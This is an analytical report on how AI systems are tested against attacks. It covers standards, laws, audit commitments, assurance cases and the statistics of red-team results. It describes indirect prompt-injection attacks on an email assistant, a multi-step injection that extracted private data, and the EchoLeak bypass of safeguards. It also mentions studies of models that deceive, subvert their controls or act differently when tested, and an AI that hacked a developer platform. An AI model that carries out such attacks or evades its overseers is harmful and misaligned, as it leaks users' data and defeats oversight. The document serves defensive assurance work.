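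## What standards, laws and procurement rules require

Standards bodies, legislators and government buyers can require organisations to test AI systems against attacks, and insurers can make testing a condition of cover. Their documents differ on who must test, against which attacks, when, how independent the tester must be, and the consequences of not complying. Most barely specify how hard the tester must try, and none of those described here sets a maximum attack success rate. A company could comply with several of them by running a static test, even if an adaptive attacker could easily get past its system's defences.

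### A European security standard

In December 2025 the European standards organisation ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which was developed from a voluntary code that the UK government had published that January. The standard covers AI systems intended for deployment. Most of its duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and on system operators, who put one to use. The company with the email assistant is a system operator, and is also a developer if it adapts the assistant.

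ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company can ignore a "should" and still comply. The main testing provisions use both.

| Provision | Who | What they do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Release only what they have "tested as part of a security assessment process" | Required |
| 5.2.5-2 | Operators | Test "prior to the system being deployed", with developers' support | Required |
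| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Required |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Use "independent security testers" with relevant skills | Recommended |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Share their findings with operators | Recommended |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Test again after a major update, as if it were a new model | Recommended |

Under these provisions, the company must test its assistant before giving it to staff, but its own employees may do this. The supplier must help but need not share its own test results. If the IT department later adds a tool for approving invoices, the company must redo its threat modelling, though no provision clearly requires it to repeat the security test.

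ETSI places a broad duty on developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks. The provision on threat modelling gives three examples of attacks to consider: data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's answers. Indirect prompt injection isn't among them, although the introduction cites it as a reason for having the standard. The list isn't exhaustive, so a careful company would add indirect prompt injection, the attack that matters most for its assistant, rather than treat the three examples as a checklist.

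Some of the more useful requirements don't involve testing. An AI system must have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and somebody must assess the risk of each permission. Operators must log what the system and its users do. If the company let its AI sales assistant search a payroll folder it didn't need, it would breach the standard even if no attack had ever succeeded.

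The ETSI standard becomes binding mainly when a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator refers to it. ETSI can't fine anyone for ignoring it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but adoption doesn't make it law. Compliance also doesn't create a legal presumption that a product meets the EU AI Act, because the Act reserves that presumption for standards that the European Commission has formally listed for the purpose.

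### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act carries fines. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers sales enquiries would not normally be high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably would. So would the hospital's skin classifier if somebody sold it as a medical device.

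Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its defences must deal with poisoned data, poisoned components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but an email that makes a system misbehave fits the general description reasonably well.

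The article requires resilience but does not specify a test. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The provider therefore chooses the pass mark, though not after seeing the results, and for most of the listed uses it may also judge its own compliance. For medical devices that need an outside assessor under existing product rules, an outside body normally judges compliance. Breaches can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

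Under the Act as passed, suppliers of high-risk systems were to meet these duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 55 already applies to the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning the potential for very large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must evaluate the model, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests, and protect it against theft and other security threats. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

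Developers can show compliance with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally expects them to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. It allows exceptions, for example for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The tests target systemic risks, such as help with making weapons. The theft of one company's draft contract is a much smaller harm, so a developer could meet every requirement and still know little about how its model behaves inside the email assistant.

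### US federal agencies and NIST

US federal agencies choose their security measures from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of controls. The catalogue includes penetration testing, but NIST's standard selections require it only for systems whose failure would have severe consequences, and the tester must then be independent. Red-team exercises are optional.

NIST is adapting this catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls for a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 plan covers generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The email assistant would come under single agents. Agencies already know how to check these controls, which is an advantage of overlays. Overlays are also as flexible as the catalogue, since the agency usually decides how often and how thoroughly to test.

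A second NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The December 2025 preliminary draft has three parts, on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first deals with attacks on AI systems. The profile helps organisations set priorities but doesn't prescribe a test, and it is voluntary for private companies.

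Federal agencies must also follow the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems in realistic conditions before use. If an agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it can send queries and study the answers. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver, which is a stronger sanction than most others in this section. However, the memorandum doesn't require testers to act as attackers.

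In June 2026 the president signed a further order, this one on the most advanced models. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists its aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and hardening government and private systems against outside threats. According to the trade site PPC Land, the order allows 30 days for a government review of these models before release, after industry objected to a draft that allowed 90. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed version. Thirty days is ample for the kind of expert search that finds a jailbreak in hours, but short for studying every product that companies will build on a model.

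### A Pentagon exercise with 800 findings

Defence departments have their own reason to test AI, because they buy it for uses where failure can kill. In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a crowdsourced red-teaming exercise for military medicine with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. More than 200 participants, mostly clinicians and health analysts, examined three popular language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot.

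The Pentagon reported over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four per participant. This shows that the models were not ready for unsupervised use on patients. The count can't be turned into an attack success rate, because that would require the number of attempts, and a "finding" could be anything from a biased summary to a way around a safeguard. The models are also long out of date.

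Doctors can spot dangerous omissions in a summary that security specialists would miss, but most have no experience of writing prompt injections or revising them until one works. The exercise's eight hundred findings from clinicians are therefore good evidence about medical errors but rather weak evidence about how the models would fare against a hostile intelligence service.

The office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers. The tests would then be easy to repeat, and the office could give every bidder the same questions. But the work of 200 people would become a fixed test that suppliers could learn to pass.

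SABER, launched in 2025 by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is closer to an adversarial test of a finished system. It aims to build a permanent red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team is meant to use physical changes to the surroundings, cyber attacks and electronic warfare as well as attacks on the model. Testing the whole system matters because, in the test of commercial cars on a car-park roof, most attacks that had worked on research models failed on the complete car.

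### Britain's market for outside assurance

Many organisations lack the skills to run such tests and would have to pay someone else. The UK has no general AI law requiring this, but its technology department, DSIT, has tried to encourage the market. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy, and DSIT thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of the total.

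The roadmap names four problems:

- **Quality.** Nobody has settled what good AI assurance consists of. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the organisations that issue certificates, had not accredited any of the existing certifications.
- **Skills.** The work calls for knowledge of machine learning, law, ethics, data governance and technical standards, and firms struggle to find people who have it.
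- **Access to information.** Assurers depend on developers for details of the system that they are supposed to check.
- **Pace.** AI changes quickly, so a method of assessment can be out of date soon after someone has agreed on it.

A buyer can't easily tell a good assessment from a bad one, so the cheapest assessor has an advantage. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the roadmap considers three ways the government could improve quality: supporting certification of assessors, certification of their methods, or accreditation of their firms. Certifying assessors seems the easiest to begin with because methods are still changing. But even a well-qualified assessor can produce a useless report if the client restricts what they may examine.

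The trade association techUK lists the government's first steps as a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, work on best practice for sharing information, and an £11 million government fund. All of these are voluntary, and the roadmap did not require any developer to hire an assessor. The government that published it left office in 2026.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six American developers (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) made a more specific promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document sets out four layers of oversight: the company monitors its models, an internal team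 checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

Outside assessors are to check whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in ANI's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This is a narrower question than whether the controls are good enough, because a filter built to recognise known injections may work as intended and still miss an adaptive attacker's. The first layer also concentrates on models that could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, or that hack other systems themselves, and does not mention a stranger hijacking a customer's assistant. Microsoft, whose Copilot was the target of EchoLeak, did not sign.

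The accord contained no dates. After a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
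- By the same day, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the White House also calls these standards "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

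The accord sets no consequence for a company that breaks its promise. The president called it "morally binding", and Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. A broken promise might still hurt a company in court. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and a plaintiff in such a case could point to a safeguard that the defendant had promised but never audited. No court has yet tested this use of the accord.

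### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Two of the signatories had given outsiders access before the December meeting. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require what it calls narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic's work, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

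METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

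That may well be true, but it means readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. They at least know this, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An ordinary consultant's report might have omitted the same evidence without saying so.

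OpenAI began a narrower scheme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two of the assessors have given details:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it.
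- Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers could mistake a four-month study of one kind of misbehaviour for a general approval of OpenAI's models.

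OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged it similarly, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Both points seem right. The pilot could still grow into what Altman promised, and the first reports will show how freely the assessors can write.

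None of these published plans would show whether a stranger's email can make the company's assistant send out a contract. METR's report covered the pace of research, and the other two studies cover what models do without an attacker's influence. The company may benefit indirectly if the evaluators make developers more careful, but it still needs its own test.

### Who should do the auditing

The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", and people from each group have argued that the other's methods are not enough.

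Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work. Another auditor made a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

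Schellman sells the kind of assurance Desai recommends, as the article discloses. Strict entry requirements would bring work to established firms and might exclude small research groups that know more about attacking models. The criticism is still sound, because anyone can check that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

Research groups have the opposite strengths. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model will miss important risks, because a model can do harm inside the developer's company before release, much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, and a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. An assessor who inspected only documents would miss the same things. Apollo Research also has an interest here, since it published the paper in September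 and became an embedded evaluator in November.

The sharpest criticism of the research groups concerns their independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

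Gyges is right that METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release. An audit firm couldn't stop one either, because the accord gives no one that power. The argument from accountancy also supports both sides, since accountants have strict rules on personal ties but are paid by the companies they audit. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and an ordinary audit firm with one very large AI client might find that standard hard to meet.

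Splitting the work by type of claim would resolve much of the dispute. An audit firm is well placed to check that the company logs every message its assistant sends, that an employee approves outside replies, and that nobody has widened the assistant's permissions since the last review. Skilled attackers are better placed to test whether an injection can get past those measures. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything, and cites a new service that combines a standard audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such a service would probably be more useful to a company that buys an assistant than an evaluator embedded at the model's developer. That depends on the attackers adapting to the company's defences, and somebody must also decide what result is good enough.

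### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Who must test | Against which attacks | When | How independently | If they fail to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators | Adversarial attacks in general, with three examples for threat modelling | Before release and before deployment | Outside testers recommended | No penalty, unless a contract or law adds one |
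| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, model flaws | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Self-assessment for most listed uses | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers | Attacks that reveal systemic risks | Since August 2025 | Outside evaluators expected under a voluntary code | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
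| NIST controls and AI overlays | Federal agencies, others by choice | Depends on the system and the controls chosen | Set largely by the agency | Independent penetration testers for the most critical systems | The agency may refuse to let the system operate |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | None specified | Before use | No outside tester required | The agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
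| Pentagon medical exercise | Nobody, it was a pilot | Whatever clinicians could find | 2024 | Participants from outside the model developers | None |
| UK assurance roadmap | Nobody | None specified | No date | Encourages third-party assessors | None |
| White House accord | Six signatories | None specified, and the focus is on dangerous abilities and models that hack | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026, no date for results | External auditor or evaluator, with independence undefined | "Morally binding" only |

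## How test results become an argument that a system is secure enough

The company with the email assistant could satisfy most of these rules and still have to decide whether its test results justify giving the assistant to staff. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it for weaknesses.

Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence, which defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The application and environment matter for AI because a model that is harmless when it drafts replies can be dangerous when it can open payroll files.

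### A published example

An assurance case divides its main claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. It also lists the assumptions each sub-claim needs and any doubts about it. A critic can challenge the evidence or point out that the main claim could be false even if every sub-claim is true.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a full case for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. It rests on three sub-claims:

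- Helping novices along one particular route to harm is the only way the assistant could exceed the limit.
- The risk from that route stays below the limit while the safeguards and procedures are in place.
- The developer will keep them in place.

Most of the testing supports the second sub-claim. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid attackers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each attacker gets answered and how many hours that takes. Banning the attackers' accounts during this test would waste their time, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds hours to each attacker's recorded time, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get round a ban.

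A formula then turns hours into harm:

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards delay success. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would reach a certain chance of success after 50 days, and getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another 100. The novice would then reach that chance only after 150 days, when many people would already have given up. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant.

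Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Expert assessment is the only evidence for several sub-claims, including the claim that the requests are representative. That is a serious weakness, but readers can at least see exactly where the argument depends on judgement.

### A case for the email assistant

Suppose the company wants the assistant to still be able to read outside mail, search every folder and send messages. The company has added a filter on incoming mail and a program that checks outgoing messages. The main claim is that an outsider who fits the threat model has at most a 5% chance of using the assistant to get text from a confidential file over the next six months.

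| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the outsiders who matter | A list of everyone who can put text in front of the assistant | Outsiders have no account on company systems | A thief may be using a real customer's mailbox |
| Hostile mail hardly ever makes the assistant try to disclose a file | Adaptive attacks on the assistant as installed | The testers are at least as skilled as the attacker | Someone may find a message that the testers missed |
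| If the assistant tries, the text can't get out | A fake secret in a test folder, with all network traffic recorded | Every tool call and link goes through the checking program | A permitted website may pass data on |
| Staff would notice a leak and switch the assistant off within an hour | An unannounced drill with the decoy contract | Someone reads the alerts | Reworded text may not set off an alert |
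| The assistant in use is the one that the testers attacked | A record of versions, settings and permissions | The supplier announces changes | The supplier may change the model without notice |

Writing the case out shows that the sub-claim about noticing a leak doesn't support the main claim, because the attacker already has the contract by the time anyone reacts. It supports a separate claim about how many files an attacker could take.

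The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If 1% of hostile messages fool the assistant and the outgoing check independently misses 1% of leaks, the combined rate is one in 10,000. The real rate could be higher, because an attacker who knows about both safeguards will write a message to beat both, and EchoLeak got past four safeguards with one email.

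### Choosing what to attack

The threat model determines what the tests can prove, so it should be based on the harm the company fears rather than the attacks its testers already know. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team starts with the possible damage and works backwards to the ways of causing it. One example is an indirect prompt injection that makes an email assistant show its user a malicious link.

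Testing the parts separately shows which barrier is stopping attacks, and testing the whole system shows which attacks still get past all the parts together. In one product, Bullwinkel and colleagues found an outdated video component that let a specially made file reach internal resources, a flaw that talking to the model would not have revealed. In another operation, they injected prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, planted a second injection that made the system write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data.

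The case should also cover the testers' incentives. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the testers earn large sums for success, own no shares in the developer and have at least as much information as a real attacker. The developer doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through routine patching, so that the safeguards don't become good at stopping only these testers.

### What 1,000 failed attacks show

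Suppose the testers send 1,000 hostile messages and none succeeds. If each message independently had a probability p of success, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

| Tests, all clean | Highest success rate consistent with the result | Successes in 100,000 hostile messages at that rate |
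|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3 |

A report of zero failures should therefore also give the upper limit on the failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) does this for a method of evaluating AI. A check for false alarms found none in 20 components, and the result passed only because the upper limit of 13.9% was below a tolerance of 20% set in advance. A report should also name the type of interval, because the limit depends on it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which splits the 5% error probability between both ends and so gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n after n tests with no failures.

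A limit of 0.3% is far too high to support the company's main claim. If the outsider sends 2,000 messages and the attempts are independent, the success rate per message has to be below about 0.0026% to keep the chance of at least one success under 5%. Showing that would take about 117,000 tests with no successful attacks.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses similar arithmetic to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds that a system has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. After 520 clean prompts, the size of one public benchmark, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall about 14-fold, but the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% fall by less than a quarter. For harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Benchmarks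 can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

These figures hold only if the judge grades every result correctly. If it misses a fifth of successful attacks, the limit after 1,000 tests with no recorded success rises from 0.30% to 0.37%. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes a 25-case jailbreak test graded by a language model that was right 92% of the time. All nine models tested were vulnerable to some degree. Even with a perfect judge, a model that passed all 25 cases could still fail about 11% of similar ones.

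Judges can also distort comparisons between systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

### Attackers don't sample at random

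The 3/n limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of the messages attackers will send, but they are a sample of the messages the testers thought of. Suppose the 1,000 messages were rewordings of five tricks, and each trick works or fails regardless of wording. The testers have then run only five tests, which gives an upper limit of 45%, and even that limit does not rule out a sixth trick that would work every time.

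A real attacker's attempts aren't independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of jailbreaking, where the attacker keeps changing the prompt.

A failed attack is still evidence if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a weak system. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failure cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. For a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, the same reduction takes more than five independent failures. A buyer who knew only that each campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems could not tell which one's failure was stronger evidence.

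The company can roughly gauge its testers' ability by giving them a second copy of the assistant with a known flaw. If they don't find that flaw, their failure to find one in the real assistant is little evidence that it is secure.

### Hours, cost, coverage and harm

| Measure | What it helps to decide | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours to a break | Whether casual attackers will give up | Once one person finds a method, others can copy it in minutes |
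| Cost of a break | Whether the attack is worth the money | Attackers can share the cost or sell the method |
| Coverage of attack types | Where nobody has looked yet | A long list may leave out the type that works |
| Harm after a break | How much authority the assistant should have | The answer changes with every new folder or tool |

Hours of testing need the same care as counts. If four testers work for 40 hours each and all fail, the company knows only that 160 hours of testing produced no break. If breaks happen at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is three breaks per 160 hours, or one every 53. A single attacker with three weeks, about 120 hours, could have an 89% chance of success. The constant rate is a crude assumption, but the calculation shows that 160 hours is a small test relative to the company's own threat model.

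The cost of an attack is a useful measure because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues put it, operational security aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it. If a rival would pay $20,000 for the draft contract and breaking into the system costs $3,000, a defence that doubles the cost to $6,000 doesn't change the rival's decision.

Test coverage is easy to inflate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an automated tool with more than 45 attacks and more than 450 ways of transforming a prompt. It reports that the tool cuts the work from weeks to hours and had a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout. These results, which come from the company that makes the tool, are evidence that testing has become faster, but they don't show which parts of another product the tool would leave untested.

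The company would do better to count combinations of entry point and harm, such as an attachment that changes bank details or a saved document that extracts a contract. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that tests should match the product's subject, such as attacks about banking for a banking chatbot, and that defences built mainly for English may fail in other languages.

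Tests also need to cover ordinary work. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, created harmless tasks because an existing benchmark contained only attacks and traps. Adding a short set of safety rules to the agents' prompts lowered their scores on these harmless tasks by about 5% on average.

### When to test again

Repeating the attack that prompted a fix isn't enough to show that the fix works. If the attack worked 10% of the time and the fix did nothing, 20 attempts in a row would still fail about 12% of the time, and the flaw would be wrongly recorded as repaired. Testers should also look for variants of the attack, since SearchLeak appeared less than a year after EchoLeak, and check that the assistant still does its job after the fix.

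| What has happened | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or retrains the model | Adaptive attacks on the whole assistant |
| Someone adds a tool, folder or permission | The threat model, then attacks on each new route |
| Someone changes a filter or the hidden instructions | Past successful attacks, new variants and ordinary tasks |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | That attack, adapted to the assistant |
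| An alert or incident occurs | Tests of whichever sub-claim it puts in doubt |
| Six months pass without any of these | A short adaptive test and a leak drill |

Developers can update a system faster than anyone can fully test it. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer patches its safeguards every 24 hours, while its red team keeps searching for new attacks throughout deployment, including on black markets. If the estimated risk is projected to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to correct it. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to reach the limit after the safeguards fail completely, because novices need a long time to cause this kind of harm.

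The company can't count on having that month, because a contract can leak in seconds, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't yet deal with fast harms. Monitoring the assistant can show that the case no longer holds, but only after the first file has leaked. Monitoring is still essential, because Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that no test that ends at approval can rule out an attacker who waits until then to act.

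### Is red teaming security theatre?

Testing may have no effect on what a company does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 research papers and six public red-teaming exercises on early chatbots such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the exercises published examples of what the testers found. Crowdsourced testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to pick harms that were easy to produce. Descriptions of the fixes were often too vague for outsiders to judge them.

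Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", and that presenting it as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". They added that an internal team may never recommend stopping a release because it has conflicting interests, while an external team that would recommend it often has no power to stop the release.

Six exercises with public reports are a small and unrepresentative sample, and releasing a model after fixing it can be the right decision. Feffer and colleagues also found that each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object mainly to vague tests and to the claims people base on them.

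Microsoft's team answers the charge of vagueness well by describing every operation in the same terms: the system, the person the testers imitate, their methods, the weakness and the damage. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. It uses automated tools to test at scale and people to judge matters such as medical advice or another culture's norms. Bullwinkel and colleagues also accept that the work will never be complete, and recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair.

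Microsoft's red team says little in its paper about whether product decisions depend on its results. The paper describes how one product team updated and isolated a faulty video component, but doesn't count the flaws fixed or launches delayed. The red team only finds problems, and the product teams have to fix them. This division is sensible, but a finding can easily go unfixed.

Srivastava and colleagues defend automated red teaming as "no longer optional", although much of the evidence they review supports its critics. That evidence, like the adaptive attacks on published defences, shows that systems can "pass the test but fail the goal". They recommend automated tests for breadth and human experts for new or complex attacks. This advice is reasonable, but the studies behind it measure whether attacks work, not whether organisations suffer fewer attacks when they test.

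*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI red teaming has become too narrow. Red teams in the older, military sense question a whole plan, while AI red teams mostly look for technical flaws in models. A red team of the older kind might ask why an AI sales assistant can open draft contracts at all.

A test is theatre if no possible result would change the company's decision to launch, however skilled the attackers are. The company can avoid this by deciding beforehand which results would stop the launch. Feffer and colleagues' proposed questions for red teams include what level of risk is acceptable, who will make the fixes and how to hold people accountable. For the assistant, one rule could be that any text from the fake secret in outgoing traffic stops the launch until a new round of attacks fails.

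### When to remove a permission instead

The company needed about 117,000 clean tests to support its main claim, and even those would have covered only the kinds of message its testers wrote. Another thousand tests would make the claim little more believable. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like the NIST taxonomy, advise designers to plan for hostile input that reaches the model and controls its output.

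On that assumption, the company should change the assistant, for example by letting it search only the price list and product sheets and reply only to the customer who wrote. The main claim then depends on whether the assistant's account can open the confidential folders, which a program can check every night, and on whether anyone has put confidential text in the product folder. It no longer depends on how the model reacts to hostile mail.

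*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability and arguing that safeguards contain it. Removing the permission lets the company replace the second argument, which is harder to make, with something close to the first. The model may be as easy to trick as before, but it no longer has access to a contract it could disclose. The drawback is that employees must write the replies that need information from other files.

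More testing is the better response when failures are limited, reversible and common enough to measure. For example, the restricted assistant can still quote a wrong price. If the company can tolerate that in 1% of replies, 300 tests without a wrong price, on a fair sample of ordinary mail, would support the claim that the assistant stays within that limit. Hostile mail would still need separate tests. Removing permissions makes less sense here, since an assistant that can't quote prices is of little use to a sales team.

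### Who accepts what is left

Someone has to accept the remaining risk, and that person should be accountable for the business result and able to switch the assistant off. For the email assistant, that might be the sales director. The testers shouldn't accept the risk, because their job is to report what they found, and neither should the supplier, which loses little if the contract leaks. Srivastava and colleagues suggest a chart that names who does each task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform.

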